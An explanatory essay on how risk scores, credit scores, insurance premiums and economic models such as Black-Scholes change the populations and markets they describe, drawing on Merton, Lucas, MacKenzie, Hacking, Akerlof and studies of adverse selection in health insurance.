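# How risk scores and premiums change the populations they describe

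## What does it mean for a risk score to change what it predicts?

A risk score is a number, usually a probability, that estimates how likely a person is to have a stated outcome, such as defaulting on a loan or returning to hospital within a month of leaving. Banks, insurers, hospitals and courts use risk scores to decide whom to lend to, what to charge, whom to treat and whom to release. Sometimes those decisions change the outcome that the score estimates. Computer scientists use the term performativity, borrowed from the social sciences, for a prediction's capacity to change what it describes. A score can have this effect only once it is deployed, meaning that it is put to use and decisions about people depend on it.

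### From old records to a decision

To make a risk score, an analyst starts with people whose outcomes are already on record. A lender's files show what it knew about each borrower at the start (income, debts, missed payments) and whether that borrower repaid. The analyst fits a formula that estimates the chance of default from the starting information, and the lender applies the formula to new applicants. This assumes that new applicants will behave like past borrowers with similar files.

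The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in *What is a credit score?*, describes a credit score as a prediction of credit behaviour based on a person's credit reports. Most American credit scores run from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for safer borrowers, so a lender still has to work out the default rate for each range of scores.

The simplest way for an institution to act on a score is to set a cutoff and act only on people at or above it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain where a cutoff comes from using ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can operate conservatively or more extensively, and a common recommendation is to operate extensively when that chance is 10% or higher. Write p for the chance of malignancy, B for the benefit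 of the extensive operation to a woman with a malignant tumour, and H for its harm to a woman with a benign one. The extensive operation is worth doing when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, so the cutoff falls where p/(1 − p) = H/B. At 10% that ratio is 1/9, so anyone who adopts this cutoff has accepted that the benefit is nine times the harm. Clinicians from different countries proposed cutoffs from 5% to 40%, so the same woman with the same score could have a different operation in a different hospital.

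The other way is a price. Lenders use both, as the CFPB's report to Congress, *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), shows. In 2024, large US card issuers approved 13% of applications for general-purpose cards from people in the lowest score bands and 84% from people in the highest. Among cardholders who carried a balance, those with the worst scores paid an effective interest rate of 26% and those with the best paid 11%.

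An insurance premium is a risk score expressed in money. If a driver has a 5% chance of a $4,000 claim in the coming year, the expected loss is $200, and the insurer adds its expenses and a margin for profit. The first principle in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988) is that "a rate is an estimate of the expected value of future costs". Actuaries also work from past records, in this case of premiums and losses. One driver's history usually contains too little data for an estimate, so the actuary pools it with the histories of similar drivers and gives everyone in the class the same figure. Narrower classes have more similar members, but a class that is too narrow has too few people for the actuary to find a pattern.

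A bank can calculate a credit score and do nothing with it, but an insurance premium is both an estimate of the customer's risk and the price the insurer offers them.

### Two ways for a score to be right

Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the people with a score of 20% have the outcome. Statisticians usually measure ranking accuracy, which is separate from calibration, by the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a random person who has the outcome had a higher score than a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

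Take 200 imaginary borrowers. Half have never missed a payment, and 4 of those 100 will default. The other half have missed payments, and 36 of those 100 will default. Here are three scores a lender might give them.

| | No missed payments (4 of 100 default) | Missed payments (36 of 100 default) | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 20% | 20% | Yes | 0.50 |
| Score B | 0.4% | 3.6% | No | 0.75 |
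| Score C | 4% | 36% | Yes | 0.75 |

Score A gives all 200 borrowers a 20% risk, and 40 of them default, so it is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish between borrowers. Score B puts the borrowers in the right order but understates everyone's risk tenfold. Its AUC comes from comparing each of the 40 defaulters with each of the 160 repayers, which makes 6,400 pairs. The defaulter has the higher score in 3,456 pairs and the lower score in 256, and the other 2,688 are ties, which count half. That gives 4,800 out of 6,400, or 0.75. Score C has the same AUC because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

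Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but the predictions would then weigh against the extensive operation even for a woman at extremely high risk.

What an institution needs from a risk score depends on how it uses the score. A clinic with fifty places to fill can manage with a good ranking, but an institution that applies a 10% threshold or sets a premium needs the number itself to be right. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that appraisals of machine-learning models across medicine have repeatedly found that studies most often leave out calibration, the measure of whether those numbers are right.

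Both measures compare scores with outcomes after the fact. Neither contains any information about why the outcomes happened.

### Rain and default

A forecast of a 30% chance of rain doesn't affect whether it rains. But it may lead people to take umbrellas, so a forecast of how many people will get wet would have to allow for that. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern distinguished between natural and social events in this way in 1928 and concluded that published economic forecasts would inevitably make themselves inaccurate.

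A forecast of loan default can change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which brought this idea into machine learning, gives the standard example. A bank estimates that an applicant has a raised risk of default and charges a high interest rate to cover it. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk further. Even if the bank's estimate matched the old records perfectly, it is too low once the bank charges the high rate.

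A score that changes what it predicts can also have more than one correct value. Suppose that borrowers of a certain kind default 10% of the time on cheap loans and 14% of the time on expensive ones, and that the bank charges the expensive rate to anyone with a score of 12% or more. If the bank's formula gives these borrowers a score of 10%, they get cheap loans and 10% of them default. If the formula gives them 14%, they get expensive loans and 14% default. Either score is perfectly calibrated once the bank uses it. This can't happen with a rain forecast, because the forecast doesn't affect the rain. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes a similar possibility, in which a lender whose model predicts less risk offers more cheap loans as a result, and could find that some people who used to look risky are able to repay.

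The example is invented, and its conclusion depends entirely on the size of the gap between 10% and 14%. If more expensive loans barely affect default, performativity in lending matters little in practice. Only evidence from real loans can show how large the gap is.

### Three routes from a score to its population

A decision effect is a change in a person's outcome caused by what an institution does in response to the score. For example, a lender gives an applicant a poor score and charges her 26% interest instead of the 11% it would have charged with a better score. She falls behind on her payments, but could have kept up at the lower rate.

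A behaviour effect is a change in what people do because they know or expect that they are being scored. For example, a man planning to apply for a mortgage reads that lenders look at how much of his credit limit he uses, so he pays his card down to a quarter of the limit and sets up automatic payments for his bills.

A composition effect is a change in who belongs to the scored group, with no change in any individual's risk. For example, an insurer covers 100 people, 50 who cost it $1,000 each a year and 50 who cost it $3,000 each. It charges everyone the average, $2,000. If 20 of the lower-cost people decide the cover is not worth the price and leave, the average cost of those who stay rises to $2,250, although nobody's health has changed.

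People who change their behaviour in response to a score may change their actual risk or only game the score, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. The CFPB tells consumers that paying every bill on time does most to raise a score, and someone who takes that advice may really become a safer borrower. It also warns them to be careful about closing old accounts, but keeping an unused card open probably does little for anyone's ability to repay. As an example of cruder gaming, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient who knows that "high-risk" patients get extra follow-up care and exaggerates his symptoms at discharge.

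The three routes roughly match categories in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), where Pagan, Baumann and colleagues sorted the ways a decision can feed back into the system that produced it. Their "outcome" loop is a decision effect, and their "sampling" loop, in which people from a group with low admission rates stop applying to a college, is a composition effect. Behaviour effects fall under their "adversarial" loops, in which people respond strategically, either by changing themselves or by changing only what the institution can observe. Only one of the 24 papers they reviewed dealt with an outcome loop, which is odd given how often writers on the subject use the example of a bank and its interest rate.

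They also describe a loop that changes the lender's records without necessarily changing the borrowers. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so each refusal leaves a gap in the data used to build the next version of the score. A wrongly pessimistic score can therefore go uncorrected for a long time, because the bank doesn't see that the people it refused would have repaid.

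In practice, the routes operate at the same time. When a bank raises its interest rate for a group that looks risky, some borrowers struggle with the payments, some clean up their credit files to get out of the group, and the safest may leave for a better offer. The default rate among those who remain reflects all three effects, and the bank cannot tell from that rate how much each contributed.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

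A prediction is self-fulfilling when it helps cause the outcome it forecasts, and self-defeating when it helps prevent it. Fybish and Susnjak compare two hospital scores. A forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, whereas a forecast of readmission can prompt follow-up care that helps the patient stay well at home.

The direction of the change depends on what the institution does with the score, which the formula alone doesn't show. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) point out that doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of heart attack, but that in small cell lung cancer they use prognostic scores to spare patients with a poor outlook a treatment they expect to be futile.

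Risk scores are often used to prevent the outcomes they predict, and these self-defeating predictions make a score look inaccurate. Suppose a hospital gives 100 patients a readmission score of 30% and phones all of them in the week after discharge, and 18 are readmitted. Judged by calibration, the score was far too high. If the hospital refits the score to the new records, similar patients will score 18%. If only patients who score at least 20% are phoned, these patients will no longer get calls, and about 30 in every 100 will be readmitted.

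### Ordinary drift

Scores also go wrong for reasons unrelated to their use. Concept drift is the statistical term for any change over time in the process that generates the data, and most of it has causes other than the score, such as an aging population or a rise in interest rates. Between March 2022 and September 2023, the US prime rate, which nearly all general-purpose card rates follow, rose by 5.1 percentage points. The CFPB attributes most of the rise in card interest over that period to this increase. Cardholders' payments went up regardless of their scores, so a card issuer that saw more defaults afterwards would have had no reason to attribute them to its own model.

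The distinction matters because institutions tend to respond to both problems by refitting the score to newer data. Refitting lets the score catch up with outside drift, which the score doesn't cause, but when the change is performative, deploying the refitted score can move the population again. Perdomo and colleagues say this is usually seen as a cat-and-mouse game.

It is difficult to tell whether predictions caused a change in the population or whether it would have happened anyway. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that standard drift detectors respond the same way to both, and they propose an experiment to separate them. For a while, some cases get predictions from an arbitrary checkerboard pattern instead of the model, and the pattern's labels are swapped at fixed intervals. If cases of a certain kind become more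 common whenever the pattern gives them a particular label, and the effect moves to other cases when the labels are swapped, the predictions are responsible. The method worked well on simulated data, though it gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs in which predictions had no effect. It became less effective as the ordinary model handled more of the cases. The experiment is perhaps acceptable for a spam filter, but not for a hospital's mortality scores, because some patients would receive arbitrary ones.

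Outside drift can also set off performative change. At the end of 2025 the enhanced subsidies expired for health insurance on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where Americans can buy their own cover. The health policy organisation KFF reports that people's out-of-pocket premiums rose by 58% on average and that many healthier customers left. The actuarial consultancy Wakely, in *Who Paid, and Who Stayed?*, estimates that enrolment in the wider individual market will fall by 17% to 26% in 2026 and that the remaining customers will be between 2.9% and 6.5% sicker on average. No risk score caused the subsidies to end, but insurers raised their prices to account for the sicker pool. By their own estimate, this added about four percentage points to 2026 premiums, and every customer still deciding whether to stay then faced the higher price.

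## How did sociologists and economists come to treat predictions as causes?

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates it with the imaginary Last National Bank, a sound and profitable business in 1932. One Wednesday, more customers than usual queue at the counters, a rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and others hurry to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so within two days the withdrawals make the rumour true.

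According to Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts as "a false definition of the situation" and leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote, he called a self-defeating prediction a "suicidal prophecy".

His real subject was race. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. After the First World War, many Black workers who couldn't get union jobs took work that employers offered during strikes, and the unionists pointed to this as proof. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton said that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had admitted Black workers. He gave no figures, and those unions may have differed in other ways, but he was right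 to compare what happened with and without the exclusion.

Depositors cause a bank run by acting on what they have heard, so it is a behaviour effect. The union case is mainly a decision effect, because the union's refusal changes which jobs a worker can get, whatever he believes about himself.

Merton's definition doesn't quite fit risk scores, because it requires the prophecy to be false at the start. Anyone with access to the Last National's books could have seen that the rumour was wrong, but a lender's estimate can fit its records and still push up defaults. Merton also warned that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof that he was right all along, and a lender can cite those defaults in good faith as proof that its estimate was right.

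### The Lucas critique

Economists met a similar problem when advising governments. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may break down when a government adopts another.

The best-known example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Take an invented economy in which unemployment is 5%, minus half of any inflation that people did not expect:

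u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expect. For years everyone expects 2% inflation, and whenever inflation unexpectedly reaches 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. An economist who studies the records correctly finds that two extra points of inflation go with one point less unemployment. The government then aims for 4% inflation every year. Workers and firms come to expect it, so unemployment goes back to 5% while inflation stays at 4%.

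Lucas proposed modeling the things a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and using them to work out how people would respond to a new policy. Economists still argue about whether anyone can measure them well enough.

Lucas's critique applies to lending. A default model fitted to loans at 11% interest describes how borrowers behave at 11%, and a bank that uses it to set a rate of 26% has changed the policy. Borrowers can respond to the new rate without hearing the forecast, just as people in Lucas's economy respond to what the government does with a prediction. In Merton's bank example, people respond to the prediction itself.

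In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern doubted that published forecasts could be accurate, because businesses would react to them. As the philosopher van Basshuysen explains in *Performative Power in Science*, Morgenstern argued that correcting a forecast wouldn't help, because businesses would react to the correction too, and so on without end. Later economists, however, found conditions under which a public forecast can come true.

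### Words that do things

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. In a 1956 BBC radio talk, which MacKenzie and Bamford recall in *Counterperformativity*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some utterances are neither true nor false. A man who says "I do" at his wedding is getting married, not describing a marriage. Such utterances take effect only in the right circumstances. At a wedding, both people must be free to marry, and the person conducting the ceremony must have the authority to do so. Similarly, a shipyard worker who has no authority to name a new liner does not name it by smashing a bottle on it and calling it the *Mr Stalin*.

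The French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics in 1998. He wrote that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". He counted accounting and marketing as economics, along with the academic discipline. A standard illustration is a strawberry auction at Fontaines-en-Sologne in France, which Marie-France Garcia-Parpet describes in a chapter of *Do Economists Make Markets?* (MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu, 2007). An adviser trained in economics helped to set it up like a textbook market, with buyers and sellers in separate rooms, and economic theory described the auction well because people had built it to match the theory.

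In the same book, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie divided Callon's thesis into claims of different strength. The examples in the right-hand column below apply his terms to an invented lender.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic performativity | People use the theory or model in practice | Loan officers look at a default score |
| Effective performativity | Using it makes a difference | They charge some applicants more than they would have without it |
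| Barnesian performativity | Using it makes the world more like the model | Borrowers' default rates move towards their scores |
| Counterperformativity | Using it makes the world less like the model | Borrowers' default rates move away from their scores |

"Barnesian" refers to the sociologist Barry Barnes, who gave the example that a banknote is money because people believe it is and treat it accordingly. A handbook chapter, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), lists Barnesian performativity as one of several new names for Merton's idea, along with Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect". MacKenzie answers that "self-fulfilling prophecy" suggests any belief can make itself true if enough people hold it. He thought this was not true of his main case, the pricing of options.

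### Option prices before and after the formula

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, on or before a set date. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (the sociologist's son) worked out in the early 1970s what such an option should cost. They showed that, under certain assumptions, a trader can combine an option with a constantly adjusted holding of shares and cash so that gains on one side exactly cancel losses on the other. This combination carries no risk, so it should earn the same interest as a riskless loan. If it earned more, traders could make free money until prices moved. For a share that pays no dividends and an option exercisable only at the end, the price is:

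C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the share price, K the strike price, r the riskless interest rate, T the time left in years, and N the cumulative normal distribution. σ is the share's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates in a year. If S and K are both $100, r is 5% and T is one year, the option should cost $10.45 at a volatility of 20% and $14.23 at 30%.

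A trader can look up every input to the Black-Scholes formula except the share's future volatility. She can also run the formula backwards, starting from an option's market price, to find the volatility that the price implies. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should imply the same volatility, so a graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line.

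The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973, shortly before Black and Scholes's paper was published. Mathew Gladstein, whose firm had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices, told MacKenzie that options sold that day for 30–40% more than the model implied. He called Scholes in a panic. Scholes told him the model was right, and Gladstein asked his firm for more money to trade with.

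Prices then moved towards the formula. Using Chicago data from August 1976 to August 1978, the economist Mark Rubinstein found that prices of options with different strike prices typically deviated from it by about 2%. For options on share indexes in the 1980s, the figure was about 1%. When Rubinstein repeated his test on prices from after the US stock market crash of 19 October 1987, implied volatility was no longer the same across strike prices. Traders call this lasting pattern the volatility skew.

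The 40% and 2% figures measure different things, so the fall from one to the other looks larger than it was. Gladstein compared market prices with the model's prices, which depended on someone's estimate of volatility, while Rubinstein compared options with one another to avoid needing such an estimate. But Black and Scholes had also found systematic mispricing in a broker's records from 1966 to 1969, so there is good evidence that the fit was poor before the formula and close afterwards.

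MacKenzie explains how traders could have moved option prices toward the formula's predictions. Black sold monthly sheets of theoretical prices, which cost $300 a month for a hundred shares in 1975, and traders carried them rolled up on the exchange floor. In a popular strategy called "spreading", traders bought an option with a low implied volatility and sold one on the same share with a high implied volatility. This raised the low price and reduced the high one, which flattened the line that Rubinstein later tested. Even traders who thought the formula's prices were too low had to match them or lose business to people who believed in the formula.

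One objection is that the model was right and traders would have reached its prices anyway as the market matured. MacKenzie replies that a large, mature market has priced options differently since 1987, as the skew shows. This is a good answer to the claim that only one set of prices was possible, but it doesn't show that the formula caused the earlier fit. Trading also became much cheaper over the same years. The New York Stock Exchange abolished fixed commissions in 1975, and index futures arrived in 1982. MacKenzie attributes most of these changes to politics and technology, and cheaper trading would have removed some mispricing on its own. He calls his own evidence for the role of spreading circumstantial. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, likewise credit both the changes in the market and the use of the theory in trading.

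There was no second Chicago exchange operating without the formula to compare with the first. The closest comparison comes from Johannesburg, where researchers found that options sold to retail investors were about as badly mispriced in modern times as in the early twentieth century. Publishing the formula was evidently not enough to correct prices without competing traders who would act on it. The choice of formula also mattered, because one that let people make large profits by betting against it would have lasted only until they did so.

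The crash may itself be a case of counterperformativity. In the 1980s, fund managers used option theory for "portfolio insurance", selling shares or futures as prices fell to limit their losses. If many funds do this at once, their selling drives prices down further. Under the model's assumptions about how share prices move, the fall of 19 October had a probability of around 10⁻¹⁶⁰. The main official inquiry named portfolio insurance as a major factor, but MacKenzie says that nobody can prove or rule out that it made the crash worse. MacKenzie and Bamford treat portfolio insurance as their prime example of hedging that undermines the assumptions behind it.

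The Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees US options trades, later adopted a model that most financial economists had rejected. It chose the model largely for the effects of using it. The model gives extreme price movements a high probability, so a crash changes its estimates only modestly and doesn't trigger sudden demands for more collateral from traders already in trouble.

### Classified people

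Traders could decide whether to buy Black's sheets, but people seldom choose how experts classify them. When people learn how they have been classified, as they often do, they may start to behave differently, and the experts then have to revise the category to fit them. The philosopher Ian Hacking studied this process and called it a looping effect. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, places finance among the fields where it occurs.

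Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality disorder. In *Making Up People* (2006), he recalled that the first patients in the wave of diagnoses beginning around 1970 had two or three personalities each, and that within a decade the average was 17. Clinicians came to regard a large number of personalities as a standard symptom, and patients learned what clinicians expected. Some of the increase may have come from therapists looking harder, which is a change in measurement. Looping makes this difficult to separate from a change in the patients, because patients supply both the symptoms and the evidence for the category.

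The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied a similar process in American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes reactions to the rankings, from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings. Most educators disliked the magazine's methods but couldn't ignore how a change in rank affected applicants, alumni and employers. Espeland and Sauder's book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) draws on more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students.

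*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) identifies Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy as one of two ways that rankings change law schools. Strong applicants prefer the higher-ranked of two nearly identical schools, so the schools become less alike. *U.S. News* also asked academics, lawyers and judges to rate schools' reputations, and these ratings made up 40% of the overall score. Few of them knew much about most of the schools, so many relied on reputations that earlier rankings had helped to create.

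The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into a single number. A school that trains public defenders for its own region and a school that trains corporate lawyers for New York are ranked on the same scale, and spending on anything the formula leaves out becomes hard to defend in a budget meeting. Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some gave their graduates temporary jobs around the time the magazine counted employment, or put weaker applicants into part-time programmes whose scores didn't count at the time.

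Interviews are good evidence of what schools did and what administrators thought they were doing, but weaker evidence of how much effect the rankings had, partly because deans benefit from blaming a magazine for unpopular decisions. Still, the gaming is difficult to explain without the rankings, since schools would have no reason to design a part-time programme around a test-score average that no one published.

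Law schools also lack the check that MacKenzie found in Chicago, where traders could profit from a bad option price and help to correct it. No one can bet against a school's rank. Credit scores are partly subject to this check, because a rival lender can make money from safe borrowers with poor scores if it has another way to find them.

### Causing and constituting

The philosopher Uskali Mäki thinks "performativity" is the wrong word for most of this. He argues in *Performativity* (2013) that saying "I promise" constitutes a promise rather than causing one. Austin distinguished the act performed in saying something from the effects of saying it. Telling a man that I would shoot him is a threat. It may also alarm him, but the alarm is a separate event that might not happen.

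In a market, saying the word "done" can itself close a deal. But writing down the Black–Scholes–Merton formula didn't itself set any option prices. Traders had to learn it, trust it and trade on it over several years, which is an ordinary chain of causes. Mäki says that if this counts as performing, then physics also performs the bridges that engineers use it to design.

MacKenzie had already replaced the label "Austinian" with "Barnesian" to avoid suggesting that everything depended on language, but Mäki points out that MacKenzie kept the same definition. Van Basshuysen also distinguishes the newer sense from Austin's. A wedding vow works through one particular utterance, whereas a prediction works through everyone's reactions to all the copies of it in circulation. Mäki seems to be right about the word, but his objection doesn't weaken the evidence, and he says he is leaving the empirical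 question aside.

Official categories often both define a group and change how its members think and act. In 1980 the US census asked every household whether its members were of Spanish or Hispanic origin. People with Mexican, Puerto Rican and Cuban backgrounds became one official population because the Census Bureau defined and counted them as one. Whether this led them to think of themselves as a group, or to vote and campaign as one, is a causal question that can't be settled by definition.

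If a lender calls everyone with a credit score below 620 "subprime" and then moves the line to 640, it has more subprime borrowers, but nobody's finances have changed. If the label leads to higher interest rates and the higher rates lead to missed payments, those are effects of the label, and researchers need evidence to establish them. Criminologists have long argued about whether the label "offender" has effects of this kind.

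### How much power does a prediction have?

The sociologist Kieran Healy worried that the performativity thesis was too easy to satisfy. Markets consist of things people do, he wrote in *MacKenzie's Engine* (2006), so in some sense people always "perform" them, and a claim that is bound to be true isn't very interesting. A recent claim about risk scores has the same weakness. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) hold that machine-learning systems in use are at least effectively performative. Their example is a prosecutor's office whose scores determine which cases get attention and which witnesses are interviewed. The claim is surely correct, but it would hold for any score that alters a decision, and it doesn't establish how far outcomes move or in which direction.

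The economist Nicolas Brisset argues that the option model never became self-fulfilling, and that the 1987 crash shows this. He is right if a self-fulfilling theory has to stay true once everyone has adopted it. MacKenzie claims only that the theory became truer for a time, and never wholly or permanently true. In *Economics Is Not Always Performative* (2016), Brisset argues more generally that a theory changes behaviour in a lasting way only if it becomes a convention. To become one, it has to give people something observable to act on, be worth following when others follow it, and fit the conventions they already have.

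Van Basshuysen treats the question as one of degree. He defines performative power as a prediction's capacity to influence what it is about, which he says depends on reach (who hears of the prediction), acceptance (whether they believe it) and relevance (whether it bears on anything they would do). A forecast that a cryptocurrency will soar has little power if it reaches only people who would never buy one. A flawed prediction can still be powerful. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth suffers when public debt exceeds 90% of national income. Governments cited them in support of spending cuts before a graduate student and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and other flaws in the work.

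These three conditions apply better to forecasts that the public hears than to scores that an institution uses. A borrower with a poor credit score pays more for a loan if lenders accept the score, even if the borrower doesn't believe it or know about it. The score's reach is the number of lenders who use it. An applicant who gets a bad score at one bank can go to another, unless that bank buys the same score.

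Van Basshuysen proposes measuring performative power by how far a prediction moves the outcome from what would have happened if nobody had issued it. He admits this is hard, because no one observes the same economy both with and without the forecast. This is easier for lenders in one respect, because they make thousands of loans and can charge similar borrowers different rates and see who repays.

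## How do insurance premiums change who is insured?

When an insurer raises a premium, the people who least need cover are the most likely to stop buying it. Economists call this effect adverse selection. At any given price, people who expect large losses are more willing to buy insurance than people who expect small ones, so an insurer's customers cost more to insure, on average, than the population they come from.

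*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account, which starts with used cars. Suppose the values of cars to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and any car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Owners know what their cars are worth, but buyers can't tell one car from another. At a price of $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

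People buying medical insurance know more about their own health than insurers do. Akerlof asked why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying it, when insurers could have charged them more. He argued that as the price rises, the people who still apply are increasingly those who are sure they will need treatment. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. Akerlof claimed only that such figures did not contradict his explanation. They can't support much more than that, because many Americans got insurance through their jobs and most people over 65 had retired.

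### Five people and one premium

Suppose five people have expected medical costs of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500 for the coming year. Each will pay up to 125% of their expected cost for insurance, because they prefer a known bill to the risk of a much larger one. The insurer can't tell them apart, or the law forbids it from charging them different premiums, so it charges everyone the average cost, which is $300 before expenses and profit.

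| Premium | Expected costs of current customers | Who leaves | Average cost of those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $100, $200, $300, $400, $500 | The $100 and $200 people, who would pay at most $125 and $250 | $400 |
| $400 | $300, $400, $500 | The $300 person, who would pay at most $375 | $450 |
| $450 | $400, $500 | Nobody | $450 |

The price settles at $450 with two people insured. Nobody's health has changed, and the premium equals the average cost of the pool it created. An actuary who saw only the last year's records would find nothing wrong with the premium and could not know that all five people cost $300 on average. The other three people have no insurance, although each was willing to pay more than they would have cost.

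People in the industry call this a "death spiral", but here it stops before everyone has left, at a point that depends on how much more than their expected cost people will pay for cover. If they will pay up to 110% of their expected cost, one person remains and pays $500. At 150%, three people remain and pay $400 each, and at 200%, four remain and pay $350 each. All five stay only if the cheapest person will pay three times his expected cost.

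Now suppose the insurer learns everyone's expected cost and charges each person exactly that. All five buy, since the three who had left can now get cover at a price they are happy to pay. The $400 person's premium falls from $450 to $400, and the $500 person's rises from $450 to $500. Only she is worse off, and if she has just $480 to spend, she loses her insurance. The losses are larger compared with a compulsory pool in which everyone pays $300, since the two people with the highest expected costs then pay $100 and $200 more. Whether they should pay more is a question of justice as well as economics, and *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification* describes attitudes to insurance as torn between pricing each person's risk and sharing it.

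### Less cover instead of none

The five people could only take the policy or leave it, but real insurers sell different amounts of cover. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models insurers that compete on the amount of cover as well as its price, when customers know their own risk and insurers don't.

If every insurer sells the same policy at the average price, low-risk customers overpay. A rival can attract them with slightly less cover for a lower premium, because they seldom claim. High-risk customers prefer the fuller policy, so the other insurers are left with them and lose money. A single shared policy therefore can't last. Only a pair of policies can, one with full cover at the high-risk price and one at the low-risk price with so little cover that high-risk customers don't want it.

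An insurer may have to sell low-risk drivers very little cover to keep high-risk drivers from buying the same policy. Suppose that every driver has $100,000 and would lose $75,000 in an accident, that the chance of an accident is 20% for some drivers and 10% for the rest, and that drivers value wealth by its square root, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Full cover costs $15,000 for a high-risk driver and $7,500 for a low-risk one, but if an insurer offered both policies, everyone would buy the cheaper one. To keep high-risk drivers from choosing it, the cheaper policy can pay only about a quarter of the loss, $18,750, for a premium of $1,875, and low-risk drivers bear the rest themselves. High-risk drivers gain nothing from this, because they would pay the same $15,000 if there were no low-risk drivers.

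Even this arrangement can break down. If only 10% of the drivers are high-risk, the average cost of full cover is $8,250. An insurer could offer it to everyone for $8,300, and both groups would prefer it to their current policies. But because both groups would share this policy, a rival could take the low-risk customers with a cheaper one that covers less. Rothschild and Stiglitz concluded that a competitive insurance market may have no equilibrium.

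### Harvard and New York

For years Harvard University heavily subsidised the most generous of its employees' health plans, and about 20% of those enrolled chose it. In 1995 Harvard began to contribute the same amount to every plan, so anyone who wanted the generous one had to pay the full difference. For a single employee on a middling salary, its annual cost rose from $555 to $1,152, while the average cost of the alternatives rose by only $144. Unions representing about 3,000 of the 10,000 full-time staff did not accept the change until 1996, so *Paying for Health Insurance* (Cutler and Reber, 1998) uses their members as a comparison group. In 1995 the generous plan's share fell by about four percentage points among employees who faced the new prices and hardly changed among those who did not.

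The plan lost money that year, and the insurer raised its premium by about 16% after inflation. Families who chose it paid about $500 extra in 1994, $1,000 in 1995 and $2,000 in 1996. Employees who left at the end of 1995 had spent 20% less than the plan's average, and those who stayed had spent 11% more. By 1996 only 8% of enrolled employees were in the plan. Harvard and the insurer then withdrew it.

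This could happen without anyone having private information. Older employees cost more to insure, and Harvard knew everyone's age but didn't adjust its contribution for it. Cutler and Reber estimated the loss to employees at 2% to 4% of what the university had been spending on insurance. That estimate depends on an assumption about how much the sickest employees valued the plan, which nobody could observe. Harvard also saved 5% to 8% because insurers competed harder for its business, though most of that came out of the insurers' profits.

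Employees who switched plans moved to health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which charge less and restrict the choice of doctor, and very few gave up Harvard's insurance altogether. Governments worry more that people will drop insurance completely, as opponents of community rating predicted they would. Community rating requires an insurer to charge everyone the same premium for the same policy, whatever their health. New York adopted a strict version, which also banned pricing by age, for individuals and small employers in April 1993. One insurer, Mutual of Omaha, raised its rates for single men under 30 by 170%.

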